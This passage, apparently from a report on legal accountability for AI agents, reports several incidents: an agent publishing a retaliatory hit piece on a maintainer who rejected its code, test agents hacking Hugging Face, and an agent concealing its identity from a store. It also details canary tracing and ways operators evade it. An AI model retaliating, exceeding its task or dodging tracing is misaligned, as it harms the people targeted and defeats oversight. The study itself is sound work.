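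The searches alone would have been weak evidence, since many teachers were trying such tools that winter. The phone number was much stronger, because very few people besides Darien would have had a reason to enter it. The internet address came from a different company's records, so it didn't depend on the phone number being right.

Police arrested Darien in April 2024. A year later he accepted a four-month jail sentence under an Alford plea to one charge, disrupting school operations. In an Alford plea, a defendant concedes that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. Police needed the email records to show who sent the file and forensic analysis to show that Eiswert had never spoken the words.

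### When the real speaker blames a fake

Eiswert's denial was true, but on the first day it sounded just like one a guilty principal would have given. As convincing fakes become common, people who really said something damaging can more plausibly claim it was faked. Writers on evidence call this advantage the liar's dividend.

Courts have mostly refused to accept claims that recordings were faked without support. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the judge accepted that deepfake technology exists but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage. In an American case that Furman cites, the court overturned a judgment that had favoured the defendant, after the defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

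The American committee has also drafted Rule 901(c) for these disputes. Anyone who calls a recording an AI fake would first have to produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it was. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a stricter standard than usual. The committee is keeping the rule in reserve because few such disputes have reached judges. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges surveyed had encountered one.

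That count can't include fakes that nobody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors indicted someone based on recordings that an informant had fabricated. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the public record doesn't suggest that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.

The draft's first step is harder to apply than it looks, because an innocent person in Eiswert's position may at first have only a sworn statement that he never said it. If courts accept that, liars will swear the same thing. If they don't, people who can't pay for an audio expert may be unable to challenge a fake.

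Provenance records can make a false denial harder to maintain. Suppose the owner of the rival bakery leaves a voicemail telling the agency to "finish off" Holm Street Bakery, an employee passes it to the baker, and the owner calls it a deepfake. If the employee's phone signed the audio when it arrived, the signature would show that nobody had edited the file since, but not that the owner was the speaker, because a caller can play a cloned voice over the phone. The phone company's record of a call from the owner's number at that minute would be separate evidence, and so would the agency's reply.

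A missing signature wouldn't prove forgery, but the employee should still keep the original voicemail on the phone that received it so an expert can examine it.

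## Who is liable when an agent does something nobody ordered?

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. It submitted the code on GitHub, where programmers share and review software. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected it. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it under the rejected code.

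In his series of blog posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib wants a human involved in every new contribution. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

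According to Shambaugh, the article contained obvious factual errors, yet about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent posted an apology, but the article stayed up and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. The agent was still running six days after the article appeared. In mid-February its operator came forward anonymously and called the whole thing a "social experiment".

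### What the operator says, and what anyone can check

The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use tools for days with little supervision. The operator says they gave it a separate virtual machine and its own accounts, and switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything it did. They told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders, and blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

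The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before it went out. One line of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Given the lines around it, the operator almost certainly left out a "not", but a court would want to see the messages themselves.

| Question | Public evidence | Operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone order the article? | It appeared 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity | No order, and no review beforehand |
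| Which models ran the agent? | None | Several, from different vendors |
| What were its standing instructions? | The agent's blog shows the same personality file, minus the last few lines | That file, plus short messages |
| What did the operator do afterwards? | The article stayed up and the agent kept working | Told the agent to "act more professional" |

The personality file, called SOUL.md, calls the agent a "scientific programming God". It tells the agent to have strong opinions, to resist bullying by humans or AI, and to support free speech. It also forbids leaking private information and being "an asshole", and leaves everything else open. Nothing in it mentions attacking critics. The file invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator says they don't know when some of the more combative lines appeared. (The copy on the agent's blog is only weak confirmation, because the operator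 could post there too.)

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the account's activity record, which shows it working at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. That is good evidence that software did the work, but much weaker evidence about whether the operator sent a one-line order first. Willison (2026), in a short commentary that borrows Shambaugh's title, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, likewise writes that it is trivial to prompt an agent into this kind of behaviour while staying in full control.

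If the operator did order the article, the law is simple, because a person who has someone or something else write a libel is still responsible for publishing it. The case is difficult if the operator is telling the truth and did not order it.

### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

The operator can't be held vicariously liable for MJ Rathbun's acts, as an employer can for an employee's, because vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is a legal person. The UK taskforce ruled it out for the acts of AI systems for this reason. American agency law has a similar requirement. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control.

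Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts already have the tools to deal with acts nobody ordered. Judges infer people's intentions from their conduct and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. They could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute it to whoever deployed the system. On this view, a broad system prompt could define the agent's job as a job description defines an employee's.

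MJ Rathbun's operator would have a weak defense under that approach. They had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so writing the article was part of its assigned job, even though the agent did that job terribly.

The operator's lack of control is a bigger problem for this theory than Gervais and Nay acknowledge. People generally aren't liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, and whether someone is a contractor or an employee depends largely on who controls how the work gets done. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes another scholar's warning that operators could use this rule to escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Gervais and Nay conclude the opposite, that someone who delegates more discretion takes on more of the risk. Their approach gives operators a much better incentive, but it assumes that the agent resembles an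 employee. An operator who tells it "respond how you want" sounds more like a client hiring a contractor.

### What the operator should have foreseen

A principal can also be liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Kolt, who draws ideas from agency law without claiming it applies directly to software, suggests a comparable rule for people who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule avoids the difficulty with vicarious liability because it would hold these people liable for their own carelessness.

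MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent a public blog, told it to post often and discouraged it from asking questions. Reading any post that named a real person before it was published would have taken the operator a few minutes a day. Negligence law normally requires people to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about, so the operator didn't need to predict an attack on Shambaugh. It would be enough to foresee that an unsupervised model told to be opinionated and never back down might publish something false and damaging about somebody, and by February 2026 it was common knowledge that models make things up.

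The operator's best reply is that nothing like this had happened before. Shambaugh himself calls the case the first of its kind and says it became possible only about two weeks earlier, when OpenClaw came out. A coding agent that retaliates against a reviewer would have been hard to predict. Later operators will find this reply harder to use because MJ Rathbun is now a well-known example.

The hobbyist who set up Dora Finch and stopped reading her posts in the spring can't say that either. The account exists to criticise named restaurants, so a false accusation against one of them was an obvious risk.

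Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents, because their behaviour is unpredictable and outsiders can see little of it. Dropping the requirement would help victims, but it would make operators pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which is effectively strict liability.

American courts generally don't let people avoid the rules of defamation by relabelling a complaint about damaging words, so Shambaugh would still need to show a false statement of fact if he sued for negligent supervision. "Prejudice" sounds like opinion, so he would have to rely on the article's specific errors. If the court treated him as a public figure in this dispute, he would also have to prove actual malice, which is very hard against an operator who hadn't read the article. Canadian law may be more favourable to a claimant. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* suggests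 that courts there could find that someone assisted a defamatory output by giving the agent roles and objectives, or by failing to add safeguards.

Shambaugh's strongest argument concerns the days after publication. By the operator's own account, the agent had told them about the negative reaction, so they had good reason to read the article and take it down. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court held that a tavern's owners could be liable for a libel about a woman on the wall of the men's toilet, because her husband had told the bartender about it and the bartender hadn't promptly removed it. The operator had similar control over the blog.

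A comment from MJ Rathbun's account argued, as a defence of sorts, that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its prompt. But an operator can also switch the agent off, which is what Shambaugh asked for.

### Can the developers be liable?

Product liability would let Shambaugh make claims against parties other than the operator. He could argue that OpenClaw's design was defective because its default personality file invites the agent to rewrite its own character, or that a safe model would have refused to write a personal attack.

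American courts have traditionally rejected strict liability for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters became critically ill after relying on a reference book, and the court held that the book's contents were not a product. Gervais and Nay report that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products because the systems both convey information and generate behaviour. Their main example is *Garcia*, the case against Character.AI.

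Even so, Shambaugh would have to identify the product. The operator regularly switched models, so Shambaugh can't tell which vendor's model wrote the article. Each vendor could also say it saw only part of what looked like an ordinary coding project.

Kolt suggests dividing liability by who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to compensate for it. Here, the operator could have prevented the harm most easily, but the vendors have far more money. Since the operator deliberately hid the full context from the vendors, it would be odd to make a vendor pay for missing it, unless its model plainly should have refused.

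Kolt also sees a danger in holding specialised agents, such as those built for medical advice, to a higher standard of care than general ones. Large developers might respond by leaving these products to smaller companies that build them less safely.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. If a developer substantially modifies an older product through an update, it counts as new from that point.

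Under the directive, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to learn or acquire new features after release. According to the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A developer therefore couldn't avoid liability for harm caused by a self-editing agent just by showing that nobody had programmed the behaviour.

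Under the directive, a court can also order the company to disclose the evidence it holds once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

But the directive doesn't cover harm to reputation. It compensates for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for professional purposes;
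- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner didn't use for professional purposes.

Under the recitals, pure economic loss alone is not enough, and only people can claim, not companies. If Finch's agent wiped a reader's family photographs, the developer might have to pay. If it drives away Holm Street Bakery's customers, the baker has to rely on national defamation law. A baker who developed clinical depression because of the post could try to claim for the illness, but would have to link it to a defect in the software.

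The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exclusion might protect a volunteer project from liability, but it would not protect a company that built the same code into a paid product.

### When the agent makes a contract

American law dealt with automated contracts long before language models could negotiate. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing it at the time. A contract isn't invalid just because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

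The act doesn't explain when an action is attributable to someone, which is the main question. Gervais and Nay answer it by looking at the decision to deploy the agent. A business that sets up a system to make purchases has shown that it intends to be bound by purchases of that type, even if nobody reviewed a particular one.

Suppose Finch's operator gives her agent a payment account and tells it to buy whatever it needs for its reviews. An order for two croissants is clearly authorised. An order for two hundred pastries probably isn't, unless the operator had let earlier orders of that size go through without complaint. Under the rule on undisclosed principals, the baker can enforce an authorised order against the operator despite never having heard of them. If the operator learned of the unauthorised order and served the pastries at a party anyway, they would almost certainly have to pay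 for them.

Agents can also make false statements while negotiating. In an experiment by Gervais and Nay, AI agents bargained with each other and reached agreement every time, but they made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A principal is generally liable for misrepresentations that a legal agent makes with apparent authority. If courts apply the same rule to software, a wholesaler that cut its flour price because of an invented budget limit could have a claim against the buyer, even though no human at the buyer's company made the false statement. The experiment took place in a controlled setting, but it makes it harder for a company to say that such statements came as a surprise.

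### An agent that shops as a human

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerned an agent that didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that it did not want the assistant in its store. Browsers normally send websites a short line of text that identifies their software. Perplexity chose not to send text that would reveal the agent, so Amazon couldn't easily block it.

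Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The user had gained access to Amazon with the assistant's help.

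Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first federal appeals decision on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents. The ruling attributes an agent's act to the person who used the agent, not to the company that made it. By the same reasoning, if Finch's agent opened a social network account under a false human name, the operator would be the one who gained access.

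But Comet's users had asked for particular purchases. MJ Rathbun's operator gave only a broad assignment and then mostly stayed away, so comparing that agent to a tool is less convincing. The court also decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes. It did not need to decide who would pay if the assistant bought the wrong thing or libelled a seller in a review.

### California bars one excuse

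In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, California Civil Code *Section 1714.46* (2025), began as bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, along with any other defence.

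If Shambaugh sued under Californian law, the operator's possible arguments would fare as follows.

| Argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to attack him | No |
| No reasonable person would have expected a coding agent to do this | Yes, on foreseeability |
| The article didn't cause the harm he complains of | Yes, on causation |
| A vendor's model should have refused to write it | Yes, on comparative fault |
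| The article states opinions, not facts | Yes, as an ordinary answer to a defamation claim |

The first two arguments are so similar that a competent lawyer could often turn one into the other, and the legislature's own analysis isn't entirely clear about the difference. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) says the bill seeks to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the final text expressly still allows evidence about foreseeability. Courts will presumably let defendants argue about what a careful person would have expected, but not that the agent's independence alone excuses them.

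The analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested the autonomy defence. Companies sued over AI had instead relied on the First Amendment or Section 230, or argued that the claimant had not proved negligence.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability and removed arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final wording resolves most of that objection. In the legislature's example, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a car then speeds up at a road closure and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to show that the design or testing was inadequate, and the company loses only the argument that the software made its own decision.

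### Is there a responsibility gap?

AB 316 bars a legal version of an older philosophical argument. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, and so come to act in ways that their makers and operators can't predict. Applied to MJ Rathbun, the argument is:

1. People are to blame for an act only if they controlled it or could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controlled the writing of the article. The operator didn't order or read it, and the vendors didn't know about it.
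3. Nobody could have foreseen it.
4. The agent isn't the kind of thing that can be to blame.
5. So nobody is to blame for the article.

The usual reply is that someone chose to deploy the agent. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it leaves the road, but we blame the driver for setting off exhausted. Likewise, the operator had control at the start and gave it up by letting the agent publish without review. So the second premise is true only of the moment when the agent wrote the article, and the first premise is false if it excludes what people did earlier. The third premise is doubtful too, because it assumes that the exact attack was the only thing the operator needed to foresee.

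Shambaugh thinks the agent may have made its own instructions more combative over time. That would weaken the case that the operator designed a belligerent persona, but it wouldn't otherwise help the operator much, because they had let the agent rewrite its character and hadn't tracked the changes.

If deploying a poorly supervised agent is blameworthy, as this reply implies, then everyone who did it shares some blame, including the many operators whose agents never harmed anyone. That consequence is uncomfortable but probably right. Drivers who read their messages at the wheel are careless even though most of them get home safely, and civil law makes only those who hit somebody pay damages.

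For crimes, Gervais and Nay would also look at the decision to deploy. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning about a risk as if they knew of it. Releasing an agent into a dangerous setting and refusing to test it could meet that standard. They still think civil or regulatory penalties will usually be more appropriate, and a blog post by a coding agent seems unlikely to call for anything more.

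An agent can cause unforeseeable harm even when everyone has been careful and its operator has tested it thoroughly, read its drafts and limited its access. Nobody deserves blame for that, but somebody has to bear the loss, and strict liability can place it on the operator without finding them at fault. This is easy to defend for a company that profits from the agent and can buy insurance, and harder for a student who runs one to fix bugs in free software. Making AI systems legal persons wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent with no money can't compensate anyone. Gervais and Nay also regard it as unnecessary when courts can attribute the agent's acts to people.

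MJ Rathbun's operator was not that careful. Their apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh has found a few clues to where the operator lives and what sort of person they are, but he hasn't published them because he doesn't want to start a witch hunt.

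## Can an agent be traced to the account that runs it?

Several companies probably have a record of MJ Rathbun's operator. The operator said the agent used models from more than one vendor, and a vendor normally records which account made each call. Shambaugh knew what the agent had done to him but couldn't tell any vendor which calls to look up.

The same observability gap makes Dora Finch's operator hard to trace. The agent posted the model's output to a social network using a separate tool on the operator's own machine, so the vendor's log doesn't show that it was posted. The baker can't access the log, and the vendor has no reason to search it.

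Asking vendors to search their logs for the text of a post might identify the account if the agent posted the model's words unchanged soon after the model wrote them. The search fails if a second model reworded the post, and it doesn't help with acts that leave no distinctive text, such as placing a large bakery order through a web form.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 this gap existed between two companies that keep much better records than a bakery does. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability.

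| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The attack ended |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it, without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own test agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compared what they had found |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

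Forlini (2026) gives the first date in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it still couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one.

OpenAI's technical report explains what connected the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was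 the attacker by asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

OpenAI was the developer, vendor and operator, so it could see far more than an ordinary vendor, but it still took a week after the attack ended to make the connection. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity by test agents on 27 June, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test.

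The connection also depended on OpenAI being willing to contact the victim and then go public. A scammer who found a victim's passwords on his own server would be very unlikely to warn the victim to cancel them. Once OpenAI had identified itself, Alabama's attorney general knew where to send a subpoena, and sent one in August.

### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

The stolen credentials worked as an accidental tracer, because they were distinctive strings that had travelled from the victim's systems into files OpenAI could read. Chocron and colleagues propose planting such a tracer deliberately. They call it a canary, and their procedure would work like this for Finch, assuming that her agent answers private messages:

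1. **Plant the canary.** An authority, such as the social network's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. Here it sends Finch a private message about a complaint, with the case number HB-7Q2X91.
2. **Note the time.** The team records when the agent received the message and sets a narrow window around that moment, to allow for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. **Ask the vendors.** It sends the canary and the window to every vendor that takes part.
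4. **Search the logs.** Each vendor checks the inputs of all the sessions that were active in the window. The abuse team never sees the logs.
5. **Return the matches.** The vendor ranks the matching sessions and identifies their accounts. It can warn or suspend a customer itself, or pass the result on for an investigation or legal proceedings.

The narrow window keeps the search manageable, because the vendor only has to check sessions that were running at the time.

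When an agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to predict where it will go next and leave a canary there, perhaps in a decoy file that sends an alert when opened. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

The abuse team should also put the canary where few others will read it. If they posted the case number in a public comment under Finch's review, a customer might ask an AI assistant to summarise the page. That customer's session would then contain the number too, even though the customer has no connection to Finch.

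If the operator has changed vendors since the post about Holm Street Bakery, a new canary will lead only to the current vendor. But Chocron and colleagues also count any passage as a canary if it is long enough to be unique within the window. If the baker argued with Finch under the review and the agent answered, the baker's comment could serve as the search text, as long as the vendor still had that day's log.

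### Exact strings and habits of speech

The case number is a lexical canary, a planted code that the vendor finds by searching for its exact characters. A long random code almost never appears by chance, so one code is enough. In tests without filtering, the vendor's search found every code planted in a conversation.

Ordinary processing can destroy a code before it reaches the model. A phone agent's speech recognition may mishear it, and an agent with a long history may replace the message containing it with a summary. A code's placement also affects whether it survives. In one test, a filter was meant to remove tracking codes from web pages before a hacking agent read them. Codes in filenames reached the model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for codes in a page's metadata. The filter tended to leave filenames alone because changing one can break a link.

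An operator trying to avoid being traced can have another program paraphrase everything before it goes to the vendor, which would erase most codes. To trace such operators, the protocol uses semantic canaries, features of meaning or style that can survive rewording. The list for conversations has 30, including Latin phrases, rhetorical questions, oddly precise quantities and appeals to gut feeling. The vendor detects them with a classifier.

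A single semantic canary, such as a rhetorical question, is weak evidence because many people use them anyway. The authority picks k features at random from the list, keeps its choice secret and writes messages that contain all of them. A session counts as a match if the classifier detects at least m of the k features.

For example, suppose each feature appears in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions and the classifier detects 90 per cent of the planted ones. A search for one feature would flag 100 of every 1,000 ordinary sessions. A search for at least three out of five would flag about nine, and would still find the right session 99 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the features occur independently, but someone who likes Latin phrases may also like citing authorities, so the true rates have to come from tests.

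An operator may know the whole list and still not know what to remove. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features from 30.

### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on conversations, on web pages that an agent might collect, and on an agent solving hacking puzzles, planting five features each time. They also tried to evade the search by rephrasing everything without knowing the list of features, and by targeted rewriting, in which a filter that knew the list replaced every listed feature it found with a different one.

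| Setting | Matches needed | Found (%) | Found after rephrasing (%) | Found after targeted rewriting (%) | False matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4 | 83.1 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 3.6 |

Targeted rewriting had little effect on web pages, because a page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, and the filter seldom removed every sign of it. The rewriting worked very well on conversations, where each feature may appear in only one message. Finch's private messages would be more like the conversations.

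Planting more features and requiring more matches reduces the false alarms. With nine features planted in a conversation and at least six required, the search found 79.0 per cent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20 per cent of the others. If 1,000 other sessions were active in the window, the vendor should expect:

| Features planted | Matches needed | Chance of finding Finch's session | Innocent sessions matched |
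|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 15 |
| 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 2 |

The stricter search misses about one agent in five, but it flags far fewer innocent people. A large vendor might have 100,000 sessions active in the window, in which case the expected number of innocent matches would be 200 with the stricter search and 1,500 with the looser one. No vendor should suspend an account on the evidence of a match alone.

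The abuse team could narrow the list by sending Finch another message the next day, with a new random set of features. If the errors in the two searches were independent, an average of only about 0.2 innocent sessions out of 1,000 would match both times under the looser rule. The real figure would probably be higher because the same people tend to match again, as they do in repeated style tests.

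Vendor staff could also read the matching sessions. One of them may begin with the instruction "You are Dora Finch" and contain the reply that the abuse team received. That would usually be enough to identify the account, but the staff might have to read fifteen strangers' conversations to find it.

These success rates come from rather artificial tests. The conversations were all twelve messages long, and a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote them, inserted the canaries and did the rewriting. A stronger model might be better at removing the canaries. The false match rate for hacking puzzles comes from only 150 sessions, so one extra match would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and puzzle sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

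### What evasion costs the operator

The main argument for semantic canaries is that removing them damages the agent. With nine features planted in each conversation, targeted rewriting roughly doubled the length of the messages and lost 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers. With seven features planted, rewriting reduced the hacking agent's success rate at solving puzzles from 31 per cent to 9 per cent.

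An operator could instead ignore every conversation that contains enough listed features to trigger a match. If nine features are planted and six are required for a match, the operator would also have to ignore 84 per cent of ordinary conversations, and a romance scammer would lose too many victims for this to be practical.

Finch's operator could tell the agent never to read messages or comments, and the account would go on posting much as before, because her reviews don't depend on what anyone writes to her. The method therefore works best against agents that have to listen to people or read their systems to do harm, such as scammers, hackers and customer-service bots, and is much weaker against a persona that only publishes.

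### When the search finds nothing

The search also depends on the vendor having kept the input that contains the canary. In 2025 OpenAI's standard practice was to keep text sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days, but some approved customers could have it keep nothing. The EU's code on marking AI content wouldn't help, because any logs that providers keep under it must be limited to outputs.

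The vendor must also be willing to help. An operator who expects a search can choose a vendor that ignores search requests, perhaps in another country. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest vendor that processes only authorised requests, and they leave dishonest vendors out of scope.

Agents that run entirely on the operator's own computers are also out of scope, because no vendor logs their calls. Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers for its investigation, after commercial models refused to analyse the attack data. It counted keeping the data under its control as an advantage. Someone running a malicious agent this way would get the same privacy.

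Chocron and colleagues reply that even serious criminals use hosted models, because those are more capable and easier to set up. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. This is a good reply for hacking, which requires a capable model. But an open-weight model on a home computer is enough to write plausible false restaurant reviews.

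Even a correct match may lead only to a reseller, a stolen access key or a false name. The authority can ask a reseller to search its logs for the same canary, since the messages passed through its systems too. If the name is false, investigators have to rely on payment records and login addresses.

### Would it have found MJ Rathbun's operator?

Tracing the agent to its account would probably have worked if someone had started within the first few days. The agent read and replied to comments about its code on GitHub, so GitHub's abuse team could have planted a case number in one. This kind of lexical canary should have been enough, since nothing in the operator's description of events suggests that they filtered what the agent read.

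The agent's use of several models would have been less of an obstacle to tracing it than it seems, because GitHub could have sent the same canary search request to every vendor, and the search needs only one matching session at one of them.

The publicity would have caused more trouble. Once the story spread, many people may have asked their own AI assistants to read the discussion, and a code planted there would have appeared in their sessions too. A place with fewer readers would have been better, such as a comment on code the agent had submitted to another project.

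Then the operator shut the agent down and, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), deleted the virtual machine and the server it used. After that, no new canary could reach the agent, but deleting those machines doesn't delete a vendor's logs. The agent had already read Shambaugh's original rejection, so a vendor that still had the logs could have searched them for that comment.

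The log could also have helped to show whether the operator ordered the article. A call to a model usually includes the agent's standing instructions and recent messages, so the log of the session in which the agent wrote the article might contain an order from the operator, or show that the agent decided on the attack by itself. This would have been much better evidence than the timing of the account's activity, which Shambaugh had to use to estimate the odds.

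None of this would have worked if the agent had used a local model. According to catalaize's *OpenClaw*, the software can also use models through Ollama, which runs them on the user's own computer. Nobody has confirmed which models MJ Rathbun used.

### Personas that vendors found by themselves

Vendors also look for abuse without waiting for a complaint, and they sometimes find false personas. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than a hundred political personas on social media. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each persona should like, share or reply to other people's posts. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had generated large numbers of short political comments for TikTok and Facebook. It linked the accounts to a marketing company in the Philippines.

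In February 2026, OpenAI said that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign against overseas critics of the Chinese government. By submitting the reports, the user in effect described the campaign's personas to OpenAI. According to the reports, people working on the campaign had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

These cases show that a vendor can connect personas with accounts, and that an ordinary marketing firm may be behind them. They don't show how often vendors succeed, because the reports include only operations that somebody caught, most of which were large or openly political. A request for a restaurant review looks innocent in a log, and the vendor can't know that Holm Street Bakery never poisoned anyone. For a small case like Finch's, the search would have to start with the victim.

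### The privacy cost

A semantic search runs a classifier over the conversations of everyone who was using the model at the time, almost none of whom are suspects. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor accept search requests only from authorised bodies, limit the number of requests, and keep a record of them. They also want someone to review each match before anyone acts on it.

Those safeguards don't prevent the most worrying use. A canary identifies anyone whose AI reads the text containing it, whether or not that person has done anything wrong. A government could plant one in a banned newsletter and ask vendors which customers' assistants had summarised it. An employer could put a different code in each copy of a confidential memo, then try to find out who had asked a chatbot about it. The vendor would have to recognise that such a request was improper, and the police may not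 explain what the planted page was about.

Logs can also be sought as evidence in lawsuits that have nothing to do with agents. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright case. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. If vendors kept every input for a year to search for canaries, litigants could demand far more data and hackers could steal far more.

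A better compromise would be for vendors to keep session records only briefly but search them as soon as an authorised request arrives. A vendor could then preserve only the matching sessions and cut off an agent that was still emptying bank accounts. It could withhold the account holder's name until a judge approved its release, as happens with most anonymous posters.

Under the protocol, the vendor keeps the request secret from the operator, which makes sense while the abuse team is still waiting for the agent to read the canary. After a match there is much less reason for secrecy, and the account holder should get the kind of notice that *Dendrite* requires.

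## Should agents have to carry an identity before they act?

Vendor logs can connect an agent with an account only after the harm has happened, and only if the relevant vendor kept a record of the session. Several proposals would instead have an agent show a credential before it places an order, opens an account or posts a review. A credential is a signed digital statement that other people's software can check. The proposals differ mainly in what the credential connects the agent to.

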